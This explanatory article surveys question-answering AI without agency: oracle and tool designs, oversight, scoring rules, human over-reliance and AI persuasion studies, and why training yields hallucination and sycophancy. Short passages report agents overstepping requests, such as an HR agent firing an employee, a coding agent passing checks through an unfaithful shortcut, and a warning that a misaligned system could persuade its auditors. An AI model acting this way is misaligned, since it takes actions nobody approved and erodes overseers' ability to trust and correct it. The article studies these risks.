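# Question-answering AI systems that are not agents: how they are overseen and how they fail

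## What a question-answering system without agency is

A question-answering AI system takes a question and returns an answer, and people decide what to do with the answer. Examples include a program that estimates the probability that a scan shows a tumour and a chatbot with no connection to other software. An autonomous agent takes actions itself, such as booking a flight, editing a file or sending a message. AI safety researchers have debated question-answering systems for well over a decade, because a very capable system that only answers questions seems to offer much of the benefit of advanced AI with less of the danger.

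An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes that its design or training makes it prefer. A predictor is a model trained to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, given the information available to it. An oracle is an AI system that affects the world only by answering questions.

The word "oracle" describes what a system can output, whatever its internal workings, so a superintelligent schemer that can only display text on a screen is still an oracle. "Predictor" describes how a system was produced, and a predictor that someone connects to a trading account is no longer an oracle. A system is non-agentic if it has both few means of acting and no preference among the outcomes of its outputs.

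### Oracles and tools

*Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by the Oxford researchers Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, is the standard treatment of the idea. The paper defines an Oracle AI as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions, and much of it describes and criticises methods of controlling one. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous. They had in mind a system far more intelligent than its questioners, with motives that might be flawed, and such a system can influence people through its answers.

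Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe older work on oracles as an attempt to contain a fully formed superintelligence. They want to train a system that never develops preferences. Both kinds of system are called "oracles", but the distinction matters because containing a system doesn't remove any harmful motives it has.

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a third version, "tool AI", in May 2012. It appeared in his long critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the idea to July 2011 and Karnofsky's exchange with the investor Jaan Tallinn. Karnofsky agreed that an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly human abilities in all areas) would be dangerous as an agent, but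 he thought nobody needed to build it as one. His example was Google Maps, which, as LessWrong's *Tool AI* puts it, plots a route with complex algorithms and then shows it to the user instead of driving the user there.

In Karnofsky's scheme, an agent and a tool can share most of their machinery. Both work out which action would score highest on some measure, given the data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool displays it, along with the alternatives and the reasons for the ranking. Karnofsky insisted that a tool was different from an oracle, which he took to be either a hostile AI in a box or an AI carefully built to want to answer helpfully. His tool was supposed to have no desires at all. Several of his critics replied that he had misread the older literature and reinvented the oracle. Their objection to his terminology had merit, but later work has tried to define the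 property he was after, the absence of desires.

### Three components of agency

LawZero, a non-profit laboratory that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal, is making the most explicit attempt at a non-agentic system, a design called the Scientist AI. In its 2026 overview, *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues break agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence.

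Affordances are the actions open to a system. A bathroom scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails, query databases and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some states of the world to others and to favour behaviour that leads to the preferred states. A chess engine, for example, favours winning over losing. LawZero says, more exactly, that a goal-directed agent breaks a symmetry by favouring one of two outcomes that are otherwise equal. Intelligence covers learning, memory and inference, which a system uses to gain and apply knowledge.

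On this account, an entity is agentic to the extent that it scores high on intelligence, goals and affordances, and removing any one of them lowers the risk considerably. A brilliant system with strong goals can't act on the world if it has no affordances, and if it has every affordance but no goals, it has no reason to steer the world toward one outcome over another. LawZero plans to keep the intelligence and cut the goals and affordances.

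Four familiar kinds of system show how the scheme works. LawZero's authors placed the classifier themselves; the other rows apply their definitions.

| System | Affordances | Goal-directedness | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with a log-likelihood objective | Displays a label or a probability | None | Usually narrow |
| Chatbot without tools | Shows text to a reader | Some, from tuning | Broad |
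| Chatbot with web search | Shows text, sends queries, reads pages | Some, plus short plans for finding information | Broad |
| Autonomous coding agent | Runs programs, changes files and databases | Works through many steps towards a finished task | Broad |

A classifier assigns labels to inputs. Training it with a log-likelihood objective penalises it more the less probability it gave the correct label. LawZero's researchers regard this objective as a natural consequence of making observations, and as favouring no outcome. But if the developers give one label double weight, the classifier has a preference.

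Chatbots are hard to classify because they can be goal-directed. According to LawZero, a language model that has learned the distribution of human text is not goal-directed as a model of that text. It can easily become so through instruction tuning, which is further training on well-answered requests, or through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers that human raters prefer. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) nonetheless classes ChatGPT on its own as non-agentic, since it carries out specific, bounded tasks. Its example of an agentic system does a whole literature review from a single request, including finding the papers, filtering them and writing the summary.

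Papers disagree about whether web search makes a question-answering system an agent. *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI* (2025) counts ChatGPT as a tool-augmented agent once it calls a search service on its own initiative to answer a question it couldn't otherwise answer. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) uses a similarly broad definition, under which an oracle is agentic if it has either goal-directed control of its own work or access to an environment. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (2024) bases the distinction on the kind of tool. A model that uses tools only for computation, such as a calculator, arguably isn't an agent, because it neither perceives its surroundings nor acts on them. A model that searches the live web does perceive them, so it would presumably count as one. Judged by LawZero's components, adding search looks like a modest step, because reading web pages is much more limited than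 sending emails and running code.

A coding agent is clearly an agent. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes "code as action", in which the model writes a script and the running script changes the environment. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a loop in which the model infers a next step, takes an available action, observes the result and bases the following step on it. That paper describes the change from language models to world-acting systems as a move from predicting an answer to selecting an intervention.

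The systems in the last three rows of the table can all use the same language model. If they do, they are equally intelligent, and they differ in agency only because of what the surrounding software lets the model do and what task it has to finish. This is encouraging for anyone who wants intelligence without agency, but it also means that a few lines of code can give the system agency.

### The dispute over the boundary

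Suppose someone trains a classifier that takes a chess position and a legal move and returns the chance that the move leads to a win. By LawZero's standard, this is a predictor with no preference about who wins. If someone then adds a short program that always plays the move with the highest score, the combined system is a chess player, which is LawZero's own example of a goal-directed system. The model itself hasn't changed, but its outputs are now used to choose moves.

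Google DeepMind built a chess model that plays without searching ahead. *Skepticism About DeepMind's “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search* points out that the model is a classifier, which sorts moves into 128 bins according to the win probability that Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, would give them. The essay also reports that in a crushing position the model does not distinguish among the moves that lead to mate, and it can switch from one winning line to another without ever delivering checkmate. The developers avoided some of the resulting draws by letting Stockfish finish the game. The coarse bins explain this failure, so it proves little about agency in general. Still, it is what one would expect from a system that evaluates each move afresh and carries no plan from one move to the next.

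Tallinn had raised much the same point with Karnofsky in 2011, asking whether it would be trivial to turn a tool into a general agent by adding a loop that uses its predictions to maximise some goal. Karnofsky answered that it probably would be, though not definitely.

One can also object without adding any loop. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, accept that, in theory, high intelligence is possible without agency. But they say that an oracle, such as a question-answering language model, is an agent if it interacts with a persistent world. It acts by producing text, which gives it less control and a narrower channel than a robot has. On this view, calling the output an "answer" doesn't show that the system isn't an agent, because answers change what readers do, and what readers do shapes the next question.

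Most people who defend the distinction reply that agency comes in degrees. LawZero says the same of each component of agency. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), grade systems by the complexity of their goals, among other things. Turning off a light switch, for example, is a simpler goal than finding a life partner or setting the right interest rate for a national economy. They suggest the number of steps in the required plan as a rough measure of this complexity. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), which borrows their definition of an agent, treats autonomy as continuous and multidimensional. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) requires a system to meet minimum requirements to count as an agent, and only then rates it on five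 scales, including autonomy, temporal coherence and interaction with the environment.

Agency is a matter of degree, but one can still test whether a system selects its outputs for their results. A chess coach who wants her pupil to win does this. If the best move leads to a position that the pupil will misplay, she recommends a simpler, second-best move. A classifier that scores chess moves gives a move the same score whether or not the pupil will play it. People can build a player out of such a classifier, just as they can build one out of a book of openings. But as long as a criterion like accuracy determines the classifier's outputs, and the likely response to them plays no part, it does not select outputs for their results, which is the feature that makes powerful agents worrying.

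The objection does show that whether something is an agent depends on the whole system. The same weights can be harmless as an adviser and form the core of an agent once ordinary program code calls them in a loop. Genewein and colleagues are also right that readers, markets and elections respond to published answers, which the chess example misses because a chess position doesn't change when a classifier scores it. A system that learns from what happens after it answers may start to tailor its answers.

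Today's chatbots only partly meet the strict definition. Without tools, they have few means of acting. But they fall short of the requirement to have no preferences because, as Bengio and colleagues observe, reinforcement learning from human feedback explicitly rewards outputs for their effect on the people who evaluate them. A rater's approval is an outcome in the world, though a small and immediate one, so a chatbot tuned this way falls somewhere between the classifier and the coach.

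### Oversight and control

All systems on these scales need oversight, which in the broad sense covers three kinds of work. People set limits before the system is used, such as which subjects it may address, who may use it and how confident it must be before it answers. They check answers during use, by reading them or running a second program over them. Afterwards, they review logs, complaints and known errors, and change the system in response. A hospital that lets a model suggest diagnoses might bar it from paediatric cases, have a doctor sign off each suggestion and audit a sample every month.

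People often use "control" to mean the same thing, which causes problems for those who have to write or follow regulations. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reviewed how both words are used in management and in AI and found the usage confused, even in texts that make human oversight a legal requirement. They propose narrower definitions. Control is operational, happens before or during use, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens after the fact, or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, repair them and create incentives to avoid the next one. By these definitions, the hospital's ban on paediatric cases is control, as is the doctor's signature if the doctor can really refuse, while the monthly audit is oversight.

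Control and oversight are sometimes hard to tell apart. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, takes place before release, but Manheim and Homewood class it as oversight because someone still has to apply a control to fix the faults it finds. The classification also depends on what counts as part of the system. In their example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end, the inspector is part of the controls if the "system" means the whole factory, and an outside overseer if it means only the machines. The same applies to software that screens a chatbot's answers before anyone sees them.

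The broad sense is more practical for question-answering systems, because limits, checks and reviews all apply to the same stream of answers. But the narrower distinction is useful for asking whether a safeguard can stop a bad answer or only lets someone find it later. Since 2024, safety researchers have also used "AI control" in a specialised sense, for methods meant to keep a system safe even if the model is deliberately working against its overseers.

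### Calibration and proper scoring rules

If a predictor gives a statement a probability of 70% and the statement turns out to be false, the predictor has not necessarily made a mistake. Its overseers need to check many outcomes to see whether it is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the claims to which it gave 70% are true, and likewise for the claims at 20% or 95%.

A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing much. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding whether to take an umbrella. Developers therefore train with a proper scoring rule rather than for calibration alone. Under such a rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true beliefs.

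Squared error is the simplest example. The forecaster reports a probability q. If the statement is true, the cost is (1 − q)²; if it is false, the cost is q². Lower is better. A forecaster whose actual belief is p therefore expects to pay

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

If a system believes a statement has a 0.7 probability of being true, honestly reporting 0.7 gives an expected squared-error penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, which is 0.21. Exaggerating to 0.9 raises it to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81, which is 0.25. The exaggerated report receives a smaller penalty when the statement is true, but the much larger penalty in the 30% of cases where it is false outweighs that gain. Understating confidence by reporting 0.5 also gives an expected penalty of 0.25.

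A little algebra shows that this is no accident of the numbers. The expected cost equals

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The term p(1 − p) is the part of the expected penalty that comes from uncertainty, and changing the report can't lower it. The term (q − p)² comes from misreporting and is zero only when q equals p. Better knowledge lowers the first term. A forecaster in the rainy town who could tell the wet days from the dry ones would receive no penalty, while one who says "30%" every morning receives an average penalty of 0.21 a day.

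Many reasonable-looking rules lack this property. Suppose the penalty were the distance between the report and the truth, rather than the square of that distance. A system with a belief of 0.7 would then receive an average penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7, but only 0.30 for reporting 1. A system trained under that rule would learn to overstate its confidence in everything it thought more likely than not, with no intent to mislead.

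The log-likelihood objective is also proper. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so with a belief of 0.7, an honest report has an expected loss of about 0.61 and a report of 0.9 has one of about 0.76. This gives some support to LawZero's claim that such a classifier has no preference, because the report with the lowest expected loss is the probability the evidence supports. Doubling the weight on one label changes that report from p, the probability the evidence supports for that label, to 2p/(1 + p), so the classifier learns to report 0.82 where the evidence supports 0.7.

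A proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor "honest" if it is calibrated, fair and non-strategic, and its answers don't depend on any preference about their effects. Such a predictor can still be wrong because it has too little data, bad starting assumptions or too little computing power. The derivation also assumes that p stays fixed whatever q the forecaster chooses. This is a safe assumption for tomorrow's rain but much less safe for a bank run, since predicting a run can help cause one.

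## How a wrong answer does harm, compared with a wrong action

Even an honest, calibrated predictor is sometimes wrong, but a wrong answer does no damage by itself. Suppose a forager photographs a wild mushroom, asks a chatbot whether it is edible and gets a mistaken yes. The error can hurt her only if she believes the answer and eats the mushroom. If she checks a field guide first, she can catch the error before it harms her.

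A wrong answer does harm only if the reader doesn't notice the error and acts on the answer, and that act does damage. When an agent makes a mistake, there may be no reader to notice it, and the wrong action does the damage directly. This is the main argument for limiting a system to answers, and its strength depends on how often readers notice errors.

### Counting harmful decisions

If every wrong answer that someone acts on counts as a harmful decision, then

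harmful decisions = answers × share wrong × share of errors missed × share of missed errors acted on.

In an illustrative case, a system gives 1,000,000 answers, and 2% of them, or 20,000, are wrong. Readers catch 60% of these errors and miss 8,000. They act on half of those they miss, which results in 4,000 harmful decisions.

The developers then improve the system until only 0.5% of its answers are wrong, which leaves 5,000 errors. But readers have come to trust it, so they catch only 10% of the errors and miss 4,500. They act on 90% of those, making 4,050 harmful decisions. This is slightly more harm than before, even though the system makes only a quarter as many errors.

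The chance that an error leads to a harmful decision rose from 20% (0.4 × 0.5) to 81% (0.9 × 0.9), which cancelled the fourfold drop in errors. If readers had stayed as careful as before, the improved system would have caused only 1,000 harmful decisions. Greater accuracy reduces harm only if errors fall faster than reliance grows.

Harm from wrong answers can also grow with the number of answers, even as accuracy improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, gives the example of a review agency. AI-assisted development triples the number of applications it receives, while better screening halves its error rate. Harmful approvals still rise by half.

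These sums leave out the benefits. The improved system also gives 15,000 more correct answers, and readers who trust it act on more of them, so the change may still be worthwhile. The example shows only that a falling error rate does not prove that a system does less harm.

### The agent's path

Victor Ojewale and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University distinguish informational failures, such as a chatbot's bad advice, from the operational failures of agents. Their paper *Designing for Doubt* (2026) cites an example from Microsoft's AI Red Team in which someone asks a human-resources agent for advice on managing an underperforming employee, and the agent fires the employee. A chatbot could have recommended the firing, but a manager would have had to agree and carry it out.

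They name three properties that make an agent's failures hard to manage. Many actions, such as deleting a record or making a payment, are difficult or impossible to undo. Uncertainty compounds, because an agent that makes an unverified assumption at step two builds the later steps on it. And the agent usually decides to go ahead without telling anyone, which leaves no record of what it did not know and no chance for a person to object.

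If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and nothing later corrects a mistake, it completes a 50-step task without error only about 60% of the time. A person who asks an equally accurate chatbot 50 separate questions also has about a 40% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. But a wrong answer needn't affect the others, and the person can stop after any answer.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), from the research institute Data & Society, examines what overseeing agents requires in practice. It draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing coding agents on ordinary research tasks. It describes a "goal-plan-execution gap", in which an agent can go wrong either when turning a person's goal into a plan or when turning the plan into actions.

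In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory computed an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speed was close to the group average, so the final results fell within the permitted range and the agent passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its results.

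In another task, the researchers had to watch for an error that is even harder to detect. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code runs without errors and the graph looks plausible, but each label describes the wrong moment in the fly's movement.

Passi and Singh argue that a person can intervene effectively only with enough knowledge of the system, enough sight of what it is doing and enough control over it. A pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. They examine three ways of overseeing an agent, each with its own weakness:

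- Steering sets the agent's limits and instructions before it starts, but the user has to foresee what might go wrong.
- Real-time monitoring can catch an error before it spreads, but the agent may work faster than a person can follow.
- Auditing afterwards can reconstruct what happened, but the damage may already be done and the records can be enormous.

The record of an agent system's work can be much longer than its answer. Researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two American cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The answer is two names, but the agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words to reach it. Someone with a map and a list of birthplaces could check the answer in minutes, while checking the agents' work would mean reading a text as long as a research paper.

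A 2026 incident at Meta involved both an agent's action and a person's reliance on an answer. An AI agent replied to an engineer's question on an internal forum, and when someone applied the code change it suggested, the change leaked credentials. Company and user data were exposed for two hours.

### Answers and actions compared

| | Wrong answer | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | The reader can discard it at any time before acting | Often hard or impossible to undo |
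| Speed | Harm waits until the reader acts | Harm can follow within seconds |
| Visibility | The text is in plain view, though the error may not be | The error may lie in an intermediate step or a long log |
| Spread | Everyone who asks the same question may get the same error | Every copy of the agent may repeat the same mistake |
| Where an overseer can step in | Before the answer appears, while the reader decides, and after complaints | Before the task starts, at approval points, and after the damage |

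A wrong answer is easier to reverse than a wrong action only until the reader acts on it. A forager can ignore a chatbot's answer about what is safe to eat, but she can't undo the meal once she has eaten it. If the developer then corrects the model, this protects people who ask later but doesn't help those who have already eaten. The same is true for people who have already had surgery, resigned or voted because of a wrong answer.

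Answers have a clearer advantage over actions in the time they leave to catch a mistake. A reader can wait a day before acting on an answer without making the system less useful. With an agent, someone has to build in the pause, and every pause takes away some of the autonomy that made the agent useful. Passi and Singh point out that agents lose much of their practical value if users have to review every action.

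A question-answering system can spread an error as widely as an agent can. A doctor who misremembers a drug interaction endangers her own patients, whereas a widely used model with the same error can mislead everyone who asks about the drug. A second opinion is also less useful if both doctors consulted the same model. A repeated error is easier to fix, since one correction reaches all future users. But each user sees only one answer, so someone has to collect the complaints and notice the pattern.

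*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into three layers and gives hospital examples of each. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects a mistake in one patient's AI-generated report. In systemic oversight, a designer watches performance over many cases and eventually retrains the system. In compliance oversight, a hospital officer uses patient reports to demand retraining. All three layers also apply to agents, but when a question-answering system shows a person an answer, that reader could stop an error, whether or not anyone has formally given them the job.

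### How often readers notice

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe conversational failures as "visible and recoverable". They assume that readers will notice a wrong answer, then correct the chatbot or ignore the answer. They offer this as a contrast with agents and give no data for it. Recent experiments suggest that the assumption is true for some readers and questions, but false in many other cases.

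For *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School tested people on puzzles that tempt them towards a wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first experiment, 359 people worked on seven puzzles in a laboratory. About a third worked alone, and the others could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the rest, with a short explanation either way.

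Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time if it was wrong and 92.7% of the time if it was right. Access to the chatbot also raised their average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

The 79.8% figure partly reflects the difficulty of the puzzles, because many participants would have made the same mistake unaided. Participants' accuracy is a cleaner measure of the chatbot's effect. People working alone answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% right when it was faulty. Wrong answers therefore left people worse off than having no chatbot.

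The experiment also makes the less favourable half of the worked example seem less extreme. In that half, readers missed and acted on 81% of the errors after the system improved, and participants in the experiment followed wrong answers at a similar rate. At that rate, the original system's 20,000 errors would have led to about 16,000 harmful decisions instead of 4,000. The comparison is rough, because getting a laboratory puzzle wrong does participants no harm, and people may be more careful with their health or money.

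*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 low-confidence questions, 76 of which the model had answered incorrectly. Participants who saw the model's two leading candidate answers adopted its suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong. This over-reliance did not appear in the same way when participants worked on smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answer. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people using a chatbot to find information, participants who trusted chatbots more were less accurate when the chatbot's first answer was wrong, although their trust helped them when it was right.

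*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) takes a more hopeful view of people and AI working together, arguing that a safety failure requires both to miss the same hazard. If a person catches 80% of hazards and a weak AI independently catches 60%, both miss only 8% (0.2 × 0.4), so together they catch 92%.

The calculation assumes that the person and the AI make largely unrelated mistakes. This is reasonable if they inspect a laboratory bench separately, but much less so if the person reads the AI's verdict first. If Shaw and Nave's participants had judged each puzzle independently, their accuracy would have stayed near 46% even with a faulty chatbot. It fell to 31.5%, which shows that the chatbot's answers influenced their judgement. An organisation that wants an independent second check should therefore have its reviewer reach a view before seeing the AI's answer.

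### What a good track record does

The worked example assumed that readers become less careful as a system improves. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how an adviser's record affects reliance on it. Students answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic, probability and facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first three of the four experiments, the adviser was a chatbot based on GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as possible. During the first four conversations, it was always right for some students and always wrong for others. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure the effect of this record.

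The third experiment, with 420 students, was the hardest test. For the fifth conversation, the researchers chose a question that the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. Some students had a conversation with it, while others saw only a one-line hint. Only some students learned the correct answer after each question.

Among students who had conversations and were told the correct answers, a chatbot that had been right four times talked 67% out of their correct answer, while one that had been wrong four times did so with only 21%. A good record made the same kind of wrong answer about three times as likely to persuade students. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% for the chatbot that had been right and 48% for the one that had been wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

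Feedback therefore helps readers recognize a bad adviser, but it also makes them more vulnerable to a good adviser's rare mistake. The worked example shows the second effect, where readers become less careful because the system has earned their trust.

An earlier experiment with 128 students tested how people respond to a chatbot when they know little about the subject and get no feedback. On the questions they had been least sure about, the chatbot persuaded them 90% of the time after four correct answers and 89% of the time after four wrong ones. Jones and colleagues conclude that reliance starts high and falls when people see evidence of errors, rather than starting low and growing as the adviser gives correct answers. If so, a more accurate system may keep people's trust mainly because they see fewer errors.

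Readers can catch some wrong answers. In the combined opening conversations of the first two experiments, before the chatbot had a track record, it persuaded students who disagreed with it 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. The students felt confident about the questions in those conversations. On the questions they were least sure of, the chatbot was not detectably more persuasive when it was right. Readers who already know something about a subject can therefore spot errors most easily, but people often ask a chatbot because they lack that knowledge.

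Even students who recognised that the chatbot was unreliable couldn't tell why. In the first experiment, those with the consistently wrong adviser rated honest error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely explanations, at 5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale. A company that relies on user complaints may therefore learn that something is wrong, but not whether its model lacks the knowledge to answer correctly or someone has instructed it to mislead.

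The percentages don't carry over to everyday use, because the participants were undergraduates and the model was instructed to persuade them, as most chatbots are not. Still, the students had been warned that the model might be wrong, and many people who use chatbots at work get no quick feedback on the answers.

Money and feedback help people somewhat in rejecting wrong answers. In a later experiment by Shaw and Nave with 450 people, half received a 20-cent bonus for each correct answer and were told immediately whether they were right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that this raised the rejection rate for faulty advice from 20% to 42%, so people still accepted more than half of it. Immediate feedback is also easiest to give when somebody already knows the answer, and there is less need to ask an AI in those cases.

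Rare errors are harder to find, even for people whose job is to look for them. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research showing that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, so checking a highly accurate system can take more effort as it improves. Passi and Singh similarly say that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its users grow complacent.

People may also lose the skill they need for checking. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models this as a "reliability paradox". In the model, people gain skill by working on cases that the AI gets wrong and lose it on cases they leave to the AI. To keep their skill constant, they must work on a share of cases equal to

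h = γ / (φπ + γ),

where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn from its failures and γ is how fast they lose skill. If φ and γ are equal, an AI that fails on 10% of cases requires people to work on about 91% of them. If it fails on only 1%, they have to work on 99%. For radiology, the paper estimates that doctors would have to read more than nine scans in ten without decisive help from the machine.

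This is a theoretical result, and it depends on how much people learn from checking answers that turn out to be right. The paradox weakens if they learn a lot from these checks, but it disappears only if they learn as much from a correct answer as from a failure. In practice, a hospital that buys a system to save its radiologists' time will not want them to read nearly every scan unaided.

### Persuasion

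Besides making mistakes that readers fail to notice, a text-only system can change what people believe and do by arguing. This is the main way it could influence events without tools. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, simply stating the supposedly correct answer persuaded students 17% of the time, while a conversation persuaded them 42% of the time. A predictor that displays only a probability has much less room to persuade than a chatbot that defends its answer.

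The largest recent test compared AI with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a chat on a non-political topic.

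The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions, and the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more. The AI systems' lead was 5.6 points over the tournament's best performers, 5.9 over professional canvassers and 8.2 over ordinary online workers.

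In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. After this coaching they improved slightly, possibly by chance, but still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write at human length and speed. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas debaters had averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds.

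The likely explanation is the quantity of information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Across the groups of humans and AI systems, the average number of claims correlated closely with how much opinions changed. This suggests that limiting the length of answers would be a simple precaution for question-answering systems. But the slowed AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters, so such a limit would only reduce a system's persuasiveness.

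The fourth experiment tested whether text on a screen could lead people to give away real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a professional canvasser whose firm had raised money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Both increases were small, but the AI's was more than three times as large.

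Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. This fading limits the danger of a single conversation, but it doesn't help someone who has already voted, donated or signed a contract. The effect may also never fade for someone who talks to the same system every day.

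Persuasion was easier in these experiments than it would usually be because the participants were paid volunteers, the policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade. The results show how persuasive a text-only system can be when someone wants it to persuade people, but they don't show that it would try to when asked a neutral question.

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a system with misaligned objectives could use persuasion on the people who audit it. Those auditors couldn't rely on noticing its false claims. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. If readers can't filter out false claims, the accuracy of what they come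 to believe depends largely on the people who train and run the system.

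## Why training produces false and flattering answers

Developers train a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers reward it for answers that people or automatic graders approve of. Pretraining produces confident, plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations, even when the training text contains no mistakes. Post-training removes many of them, but it can also reward guessing and teach sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them.

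### Imitating text

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

A model that has never seen someone's birthday can learn from other biographies that a date follows the words "was born on". It then supplies a plausible date, but it cannot infer the right one from other people's birthdays. It rarely makes spelling or grammar mistakes, because spelling and grammar follow rules it can learn from examples.

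Kalai and colleagues turn this intuition into a lower bound by comparing two tasks, writing a statement and judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the training text and half are plausible errors, with every error equally likely to appear. A language model can take this test if the examiner counts a statement as "judged valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. The share of errors in the model's own writing is then at least

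error rate ≥ 2 × (share of test items misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of real text.

The factor of two arises because errors make up only half of the test, so each one accounts for 1/(2|E|) of it. An error that the model misclassifies as valid has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates it at more than twice the rate at which it appears in the test. The rest of the proof deals with true statements that the model misclassifies as errors because it gives them low probability. A model with a small δ must give low-probability statements about as much total probability as real text does. The few true statements among them can account for very little of that total, so most of it goes to errors.

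Suppose a model misjudges 10% of the statements in a test about birthdays. Each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.005. If δ is negligible, at least 19% of what the model writes about birthdays is wrong.

For facts without a pattern, the bound depends on how many appear exactly once in the training text. Alan Turing showed that the share of observations seen only once estimates the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, about 20% of future questions will concern people whose birthdays the model never saw, and it will get nearly all of those wrong if it guesses. The full theorem subtracts a correction for sample size, which lowers the guaranteed error rate in this example to about 8% with a million training examples and about 19% with a billion.

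Chatbots often invent references to books and articles, even though publications tend to appear many times in training text, so rare facts don't explain every hallucination. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. Counting letters is similarly hard for models because they process text in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". A version trained to reason step by step spelled the word out and counted correctly.

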